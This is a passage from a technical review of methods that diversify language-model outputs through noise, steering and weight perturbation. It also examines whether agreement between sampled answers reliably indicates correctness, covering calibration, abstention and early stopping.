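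An unfamiliar prompt format explains the largest single-answer gains. Random vectors raised accuracy by up to 29 points when the researchers gave base models a chat format they had not learned. The table compares these scores with the same models' scores on a plain-text prompt, using the better of two placements for the vectors.

| Base model and test | Plain text (%) | Chat format (%) | Chat format and random vectors (%) |
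|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 61.4 | 34.4 | 61.6 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 77.9 | 37.5 | 66.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 52.2 | 69.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 84.2 | 58.3 | 75.9 |

The vectors mostly undid the damage from the wrong format, and plain text without noise did as well or better.

### Using random vectors to collect training data

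Pass@N matters when someone wants correct solutions to train on, since a program can check each answer against a known one and discard the wrong ones. The researchers tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on 32,737 problems that it had solved at most once in four tries. They generated eight paths per problem with random vectors and eight without. The vectors raised the share of problems with at least one correct path from 23.8% to 49.7%, and the share of correct paths from 5.5% to 17.5%.

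The choice of problems favors the vectors, because the researchers kept only problems on which the model did badly without noise. This excludes most of the problems where noise would have lowered its accuracy. It is a fair test of whether the vectors help collect solutions to hard problems, but it does not show that they triple accuracy in general.

They then trained the same model on each set of correct solutions and tested it without random vectors. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 40.3% before training, 42.1% after training on the ordinary solutions and 43.8% after training on those collected with noise. The set collected with noise was larger, with roughly 46,000 solutions against 14,500, so its 1.7-point advantage may come from the larger number of solutions, the wider range of problems, or both.

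### Training the model to use the noise

Random vectors disturb a model that has never learned what to do with them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to teach a model to treat noise as a signal for choosing among several valid answers:

1. Collect many correct answers to each prompt from several other models.
2. Select a small set, four per problem in mathematics, by repeatedly adding the answer that contributes the most new features, such as word sequences that the chosen answers lack.
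3. Train the model on these answers, adding new random numbers at every step to the input vectors of special tokens, which mark the structure of the conversation.
4. Add random numbers to the same tokens when sampling answers.

Their argument for why this works splits the training loss into two parts. If A is the set of valid answers, the loss on a particular answer y is

−ln p(y) = −ln P(any answer in A) − ln P(y, given that the answer is in A)

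The first part rewards any valid answer. The second, they argue, leads the model to use the noise to pick one. But the objective draws the noise and the target answer independently, so the noise contains no information about which answer to write. With two valid answers, a model that ignores the noise and gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that uses the noise to choose one answer, giving it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, has an average loss of −½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1), or 1.20. The objective therefore favors ignoring the noise, so the support for the method has to come from its experiments.

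The main experiments that add random noise inside the model are in creative writing. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write 30 stories for each of 100 prompts. They measured variety by how much the stories differed in meaning, and two language models graded quality. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training answers | Noise in training | Noise when sampling | Variety | Quality |
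|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | no | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary | no | yes | 33.4 | 40.5 |
| Selected for variety | no | no | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Selected for variety | yes | no | 37.7 | 45.4 |
| Selected at random | yes | yes | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Selected for variety | yes | yes | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Most of the added variety came from the choice of training answers, since selection without noise reached 40.1 and noise raised it only to 41.4. Noise made a larger difference to quality, but only when the model had trained with it. Quality fell from 51.0 to 45.4 without noise at sampling time, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the noise acts as a control signal. The drop may also have occurred because the model had trained only on noisy input and clean input was unfamiliar.

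The gains on reasoning were smaller. For a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, pass@64 on MATH-500 was 76.6% after ordinary training, 77.4% with varied answers but no noise, and 79.0% with the full method. On the 2024 AIME, the three versions solved 3, 5 and 7 of the 30 problems. On the programming test MBPP, the version with varied answers but no noise did best, with 91.5% at 256 samples against 91.0% for the full method. Noise accounts for perhaps half of a modest gain in pass@N, and less on programming.

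### Steering paths apart on purpose

*Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPREAD, a method that calculates how to make a model's answers to one question differ, instead of leaving the differences to random noise. The model writes N answers in parallel. At regular intervals, SPREAD takes the model's final activations for each answer, a long list of numbers that determines the next token's scores. It then calculates one steering vector per answer and adds it to that answer's activations until the next interval.

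The method chooses steering vectors that make the activations span as much volume as possible. Two vectors span a parallelogram, whose area is largest when they are at right angles and zero when they line up. To avoid pushing one path far away while the rest stay clustered, the method adds up the squared volumes for every subset of the paths. This sum equals det(I + XᵀX), where the columns of X are the steered activations and I is the identity matrix.

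For two activations of length 1 at an angle θ, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + sin²θ, where the first term is for the empty subset. The sum rises from 3.25 at 30 degrees to 4 at 90 degrees, so the method steers the activations toward a right angle. Each steering vector has a fixed length, because one that is too long could erase information in the activations. The only randomness comes from the usual sampling and a little noise in the starting point of the calculation.

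Steering of this kind can in principle beat independent sampling. If two independent paths each have a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 51%. If steering ensured that they were never both right, it would be 60%. The same steering would hurt voting, which relies on correct paths agreeing. The method relies on different activations leading to different reasoning, though Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues concede that the correspondence is not exact. They report more varied and more accurate solutions than ordinary sampling on mathematics tests. *NoisyCoconut*, by contrast, disturbs activations at random and relies on the paths that still agree.

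### Random changes to the weights

The largest claims for noise concern a model's weights, or parameters. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, published a method in March 2026 that improves a model by guessing:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model and add small random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.003, to every weight of each copy.
2. Have every copy answer the same 200 questions with known answers.
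3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Have these 50 answer each new question and return the majority vote.

In the Countdown test, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The method raised accuracy from 64.8% to 85.0% for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following Olmo-3 model and from 10.8% to 63.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. A vote over ordinary samples from the unchanged models scored 66.8% and 25.6%. The method mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning given the same amount of training computation.

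Gan and Isola think the gains arise because large trained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of models with slightly different weights, many of which are better at some particular task. They found that the share of randomly perturbed copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% for one with 32 billion. Copies that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another, which suggests that they are specialists rather than better overall.

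Gan and Isola also report that much of the improvement on GSM8K was in the format of the answers. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the grader marked the original model wrong and the vote right on 31.3% of the questions. These include the 19.0% of all questions on which the original model had found the right number but written it in a form that the grader rejected. Better answers account for the remaining 12.3%.

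The method also combined the votes of 50 copies, which did much better than the single best copy. The models trained by reinforcement learning usually gave one answer. When Gan and Isola let those models vote over 50 answers too, the gap between the methods on Countdown shrank as training went on.

### Random changes to the output scores

In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains but disputed the explanation. They first added noise to fewer weights. Olmo is a stack of many similar blocks, and adding noise to a single component of the first block gave at least 85% of the full gain on Countdown.

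They then left the weights unchanged. Each "copy" was the original model with its own noise on the token scores, as in the earlier example with tokens A and B, and it kept that noise for every question. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, with 5,000 copies, 200 questions for selection and 50 voters. They also tested a vote over 50 ordinary samples at temperature 0.7, without selection. The table gives accuracy in percent from the comparison that used Gan and Isola's own code. USPTO is a test of classifying chemical reactions.

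| Model and test | One greedy answer | Plain vote | Weight noise, selection and vote | Score noise, selection and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, OlympiadBench | 27.0 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 39.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, MBPP | 62.8 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
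| Olmo-3-7B, USPTO | 28.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 60.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 59.3 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, USPTO | 6.3 | 2.5 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

In 22 of the 28 pairings of a model with a test, the difference between score noise and weight noise was too small to distinguish from chance. Score noise was clearly better in three pairings, all on reasoning tests, and clearly worse in three, all on other tests. With so many comparisons, one or two would look clear by luck.

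Dufour and colleagues also explain why the two kinds of noise act alike. A small change to the weights shifts the output scores roughly in proportion to its size. The proportional shift they calculated for Olmo predicted 89.7% of the cases in which weight noise changed the top token. The prediction gets worse as the noise grows, and the test compares single tokens in a fixed text, so it does not prove that whole answers would match.

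### What noise, selection and voting each contribute

Voting explains nearly all of Olmo's gain. A plain vote raised its Countdown score by 25 points, and weight noise and selection did not improve on that. On MATH-500, Gan and Isola's method gained 19 points, and a plain vote alone gained 16. Raising the answer limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens had an effect of similar size, increasing greedy accuracy from 51.0% to 63.3%.

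The two papers differ most in their results for the plain vote. With Olmo on Countdown, Gan and Isola reported 66.8% and Dufour and colleagues reported 92.0%. The cause of this difference is unclear. For this model, weight noise seems far better than voting only if the lower figure is right.

On a separate test of 200 new Countdown questions, the noise improved individual copies only slightly. The original Olmo scored 67.7%, randomly chosen noisy copies averaged 69.4%, and copies that had passed the selection averaged 69.7%. Averaging the weights of the selected copies into one model, so that there is no vote, gave 68.4% on the full test, against 66.6% for the original. The noise therefore helps mainly by making the answers in the vote differ, which ordinary sampling also does.

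Choosing the copies with the highest scores favors lucky copies as well as good ones. The best single copy beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions used for selection but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Chance can explain much of this drop, because a score near 67% on 200 questions has a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points, and the luckiest of several thousand copies can score more than three standard deviations above average.

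Selecting copies by their score on the 200 questions can still be useful, because each copy keeps the same noise for every question and its score can predict how it will do on others. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers each time, so a run that did well on those questions is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Dufour and colleagues prove that selecting among such runs leaves the vote unchanged.

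Selection mattered more for weak models. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.9% with a plain vote and 33.2% or 40.4% with noise, selection and voting. Part of that gap comes from the temperature of 0.7, which was too high for this model. In a similar experiment, the plain vote reached 34.3% at a temperature of 0.12, compared with 37.4% for weight noise and selection. The researchers chose that temperature using the test results, which favors the plain vote, but the smaller gap suggests that selection adds less than the first comparison implies. A vote over 50 noisy copies without selection would separate the effects of noise and selection more cleanly.

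The chemistry test shows how selection can raise a score without improving reasoning. All the Qwen models scored exactly 31.9% with either kind of noise, the same score as always naming the most common type of reaction. Selection had favored copies that tend to give that answer.

Noise with selection also takes more computation than a plain vote. Testing 5,000 copies on 200 questions requires generating a million answers up front, and each new question then requires 50 answers with either method. Gan and Isola reduced the computation per new question by training a single model on the selected copies' answers. In the test with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the single model scored 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for the 50 voters and 58.8% for the original. Training on the answers from a plain vote might also work.

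These results do not rule out that better models are common near the original weights. Gan and Isola measured how common they are in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion and accept that larger ones may behave differently. They also accept that the weights may contain useful structure, but the reported gains do not depend on it.

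## Whether agreement between varied answers shows that they are right

Agreement between samples can help a system decide which questions to answer and which to decline or pass to a person. This is useful in fields such as medicine, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Suppose a model draws five samples on each of 100 questions, with these invented results:

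| Samples that give the most common answer | Questions | Vote right | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Four | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Three or fewer | 30 | 9 | 21 |

A system that always returns the most common of its five sampled answers gets 71 of 100 questions right. If it answers only when at least four samples agree, it answers 70 questions and gets 62 of them (89%) right. If it requires all five to agree, its accuracy rises to 95%, but it answers only 40 questions and gets 38 right.

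The best rule depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the system should answer when four or five samples agree. That earns 62 − 24 = 38 points, compared with 32 for the unanimous rule and −16 for answering everything. With c = 10 the threshold is 91%, and only unanimous answers exceed it.

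All of this relies on the share of right answers rising with agreement.

### Agreement between noisy paths

*NoisyCoconut* tests such a rule on paths that differ partly because of injected noise. It borrows from Coconut, an earlier method that trains a model to reason by feeding its own activations back into itself instead of writing text. The new method needs no training:

1. Have the model read the question, and take the activations of its last layer.
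2. Make five versions of these activations by adding different random numbers to each. The noise is 0.2 times as large as the activations.
3. Feed the activations back in as if they were the next token's input vector, for up to eight rounds.
4. Have the model write an answer from each version, and count how many of the five answers match.

The researchers chose the noise level by measuring accuracy with noise from 0 to 50 times the size of the activations. As noise increased, accuracy in all five models stayed nearly level at first, then dropped steeply and settled near chance. With noise at 0.2 times the size of the activations, accuracy was still within 2 to 5% of its value without noise.

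They tested the models on GSM8K, its variant GSM-Symbolic, and MMLU. The table compares one greedy path with the answers on which all five noisy paths agreed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K, one path | GSM8K, five agree | GSM8K, coverage | MMLU, one path | MMLU, five agree | MMLU, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 91.2 | 57 | 65.1 | 87.3 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4 | 93.6 | 39 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 27 |
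| Mixtral | 69.5 | 93.0 | 52 | 47.7 | 77.5 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.5 | 95.1 | 59 | 36.8 | 39.1 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0 | 95.2 | 39 | 54.1 | 83.5 | 36 |

The coverage figures here are higher than the published ones. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the paper reports 31.4% coverage (314 unanimous questions out of 1,000), but its detailed counts for that model add up to only 800 questions.

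The 62.0% accuracy covers all 800 questions, while the 95.2% covers only the 314 on which all five paths agreed. One greedy path got 496 right and 304 wrong. The unanimous rule got 299 right and 15 wrong, and left 486 unanswered, so it made 289 fewer mistakes but also gave 197 fewer right answers. The rule picked out questions that the model usually gets right, but it did not improve any answers. When all five paths agree, each gives the same answer as the vote, so a single noisy path would also have scored 95.2% on those 314 questions. If the system had returned the most common answer every time, it would have got 537 right, or 67.1%, about 5 points more than the greedy path.

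Agreement was a good guide to accuracy in most cases. On GSM-Symbolic, unanimous answers were right 92% to 97% of the time. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, however, accuracy barely rose with agreement, from 36% when three paths agreed to 37% when four did and 39% when all five did. Of its 430 unanimous answers, 262 were wrong. The set-up may have been faulty for this model, since these scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers had to feed back activations from its first layer because the usual method produced broken text. The paper's general claim that unanimity cuts the error rate below 15% also fails on MMLU for Mixtral and the DeepSeek model, whose unanimous answers were wrong 22.5% and 16.5% of the time.

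### What the noise added

A fair test of the noise compares five noisy paths with five ordinary samples. An appendix does this for Qwen on GSM8K:

| Paths | Noise level | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 78.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 77.8 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 80.2 |

A vote over five paths without added noise can beat a single path only if the paths differ, so the decoder must already have been sampling at random. This sampling and the vote account for 5.4 of the 7.2 points gained. The added noise accounts for the other 1.8 points, which is fewer than 20 questions, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

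The researchers also did not report how accurate unanimous answers were without noise, which is the measurement that matters most for declining to answer. Five ordinary samples might agree on as many questions and be right just as often when they do. The results are decent evidence that agreement identifies reliable answers on school mathematics, but little evidence about whether noise makes agreement a better guide.

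### Agreement as a confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested whether agreement between samples can serve as such a score, using 11 models and nine reasoning datasets. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4 and compared three measures:

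- The agreement rate of the most common answer.
- The agreement rate of the most common answer minus that of the second most common.
- One minus the entropy of the answers, after dividing the entropy by its largest possible value for that number of different answers.

Suppose ten samples give answer A five times, B four times and C once. The agreement rate is 0.5, the gap between the top two answers is 0.1, and the entropy-based score is 0.14. If the five samples that didn't give A all gave different answers, A's lead would be much safer. The agreement rate would still be 0.5, but the gap would rise to 0.4 and the entropy-based score to 0.16.

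The researchers judged the measures mainly by the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and a system that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. The next table compares the agreement rate with the best of the other methods tried on each model, which included asking the model how sure it is and using the probability of its text.

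| Model | Agreement rate | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.221 | 0.271 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.252 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.474 |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.514 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.478 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned and trained on human preferences | 0.268 | 0.523 |

Agreement beat the alternatives for every model in the table, but the alternatives were often very poor. For LLaMA-7B, agreement was only slightly better than always assigning a confidence of 0.5, and for the last Olmo model it was worse. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, worsened calibration for Mistral-7B from 0.183 to 0.216. Agreement is a useful score for some models but a weak one for others, so anyone relying on it should check it against questions with known answers.

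A few samples are enough for a rough score. Lyu and colleagues found that 3 to 5 samples were much better than one, and that the Brier score usually levelled off after 15 to 20. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that scores generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 20, though in one case the Brier score worsened from 0.127 to 0.141.

In a small number of samples, the most common answer's share tends to be higher than the model's true probability of giving that answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, point out that an answer can be the most common partly by luck. If a model gives two answers with a probability of 0.5 each, five samples split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and the most common answer's share averages 0.69. The share of matching pairs among the samples does not have this bias. In the same example it averages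 0.5, the true chance that two samples match.

Samples usually agree more at lower temperatures, so 90% agreement at a temperature of 0.4 is weaker evidence that the answer is right than 90% at 1. Lyu and colleagues' main comparison used one temperature, so it does not show whether more randomness would improve calibration.

### Agreement between long answers

Exact matching fails for long answers such as essays and programs. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compare meanings instead. They add six special tokens to the end of each answer and average the model's final activations at those tokens into one list of numbers per answer. They train these tokens, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so that answers with the same conclusion get similar lists. The method then returns the answer most similar to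 the others.

With ten samples at a temperature of 0.9, the method was about as accurate as ordinary voting on short answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.3% over six tests with the method, 72.2% with voting and 64.3% with one path. The method also worked on programming, where exact matching does not, and raised the same model's HumanEval score from 54.5% to 57.9%. The extra step added at most 0.9% to the running time.

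Its confidence scores were less reliable. Oh and Lee measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For instance, a method that gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 has an error of 0.14 if 76% of them are right.

| Method | MATH | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-consistency | 0.076 | 0.044 | not applicable | not applicable |
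| Latent Self-Consistency | 0.140 | 0.052 | 0.217 | 0.170 |

On mathematics, the error was nearly twice that of simple vote counting. On the long-answer tests, confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points on average, which is too much for a system that must decide when to decline to answer.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. They call a mistake self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all give the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, agreement may therefore fail to reveal a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

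Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two tests, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on mistakes that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A self-consistent mistake has the lowest possible entropy, so the method can hardly detect it. Right answers that vary between samples look more suspicious than these mistakes, which can push the score below 0.5.

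Even unanimous answers can often be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), Wang, Wang and Yang drew eight answers per medical question from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On harder, expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An agreement threshold chosen on easy questions may therefore fail badly on hard ones.

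How a model was trained also affects how well agreement indicates that an answer is right. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) looked at questions where the most common of 16 answers was wrong. The training method affected how often at least 12 of the 16 gave the same wrong answer.

Asking other models can expose some of these mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of the mistakes that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made consistently. But different models sometimes share errors, as the Colombian law test found. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions but on none of 530 mathematics problems.

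### Whether variation makes agreement more reliable

Khanbayov and Kurban work out when high agreement would guarantee a right answer. Suppose that on every question, the most common wrong answer has at most 1/L of the total probability of all wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, so with unlimited samples, any answer given by more than 1/L of the samples must be right. Agreement above 50% is enough if L = 2, but no level of agreement is enough if L = 1, because all the wrong samples may agree.

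They estimated L on chart questions where the vote was wrong. The three models had median values between 1.33 and 1.50, which would put the threshold at 67% to 75%. But half of those questions had an L below the median, so the guarantee does not cover them.

Agreement between samples of one prompt may show only which answer the model prefers for that prompt, so varying the prompt should reveal more. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes plain resampling, which mostly measures the randomness in a model's answers, from changing the prompt or the temperature, which also tests whether the prediction is stable and can reveal gaps in the model's knowledge.

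Khanbayov and Kurban compared two ways of getting eight answers to a question about a chart. In the first, a program drew the chart in eight styles from the same data, changing features such as the plotting library, colors and fonts without changing the right answer, and the model answered once per style with greedy decoding. In the second, the model gave eight random samples for one fixed style. Varying the style gave more accurate votes, and agreement among the answers was a better guide to which votes were right. This held for all three models tested, each of which accepts images, when the researchers pooled three separately generated sets of 350 questions. Most of the useful variation came from the plotting library, so the kind of change matters more than the number of changes. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the charts are artificial, so the result may not carry over to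 word problems.

Answers that agree across varied inputs can still be wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) showed language models the same answer options in eight different orders. Between 17.8% and 21.5% of the answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were wrong.

In a more demanding test, Wang, Wang and Yang had the model search for documents that supported other options, then answer eight more times with those documents in view. Wrong unanimous answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for right ones. The test helps separate right from wrong answers, but about three-quarters or more of the wrong ones did not change. They then combined it with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. The combined rule selected 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and the error rate on those was 9.0%, compared with 13.4% on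 all of them.

### Stopping when an answer looks stable

Adaptive-Consistency compares separate reasoning paths, but some systems look for agreement within a single path to save computation. They interrupt the model at intervals, ask for its current answer, and stop the reasoning once several of these answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng tested this method in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026).

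They generated complete reasoning paths for two models on three mathematics tests, with three random seeds each, which makes 18 combinations. They then probed the saved text, so the probes could not change the reasoning. They tried 3,520 stopping rules, which varied how many recent probes to compare, what share of them must agree, how often to probe and how long to wait before stopping. Before the evaluation, they fixed three standards that a rule could meet:

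| Standard | Largest allowed loss of accuracy (points) | Smallest saving of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 2.0 | 20 |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 | 30 |

A rule also had to save tokens in at least 70% or 80% of the 18 combinations, depending on the standard. The researchers recorded this plan in their own protocol file, not with an outside registry.

None of the 3,520 rules met any standard on the problems set aside for choosing a rule. Only 40 rules lost no more than 1 point of accuracy, and the best of them saved 0.2% of the tokens. The smallest loss of accuracy was 2.7 points for saving 10% of the tokens and 11.8 points for saving 30%. The rules fell this far short partly because the averaging gave sets of six or eight competition problems as much weight as a set of 100. When Mo and colleagues weighted every problem equally, the best rule within the 1-point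 limit saved 9.1%, just short of the 10% standard. The trade-off between accuracy and savings was nearly the same on new problems and on two further models.

Stopping early can work with a different signal. DEER stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, and it met all three standards. Its most conservative setting saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points.

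Probes fail because they force an answer from a model that may not have reached one yet. Two wordings of the probe got different answers from the same text 54% of the time in the first tenth of a path and 16% of the time in the last third. On one problem, ten probes in a row returned 37, but the finished path reached the right answer, 46.

Stopping after 12 matching probes in a row used 32% fewer tokens, but 10.6% of the stops kept an answer that the model would later have abandoned. If the model had continued in these 216 cases, it would have corrected a mistake in 155, replaced one wrong answer with another in 45, and lost a right answer in 16. Requiring more matching probes reduced such stops to about 7%, but then the method used only 8% fewer tokens.

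Probes of one path are not independent, because each one includes all the text from the previous probe plus a little more. If the model misreads the question in its second sentence, every later probe includes the misreading. A long run of matching probes may therefore mean only that the model has not yet corrected its mistake. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, 12 probes with a correlation of 0.9 carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Separate paths also share the model's gaps in knowledge, but each one starts the reasoning again from the beginning. Mo and colleagues did not vary the dependence between probes directly, so this explanation rests on how probing works and on the errors they observed.
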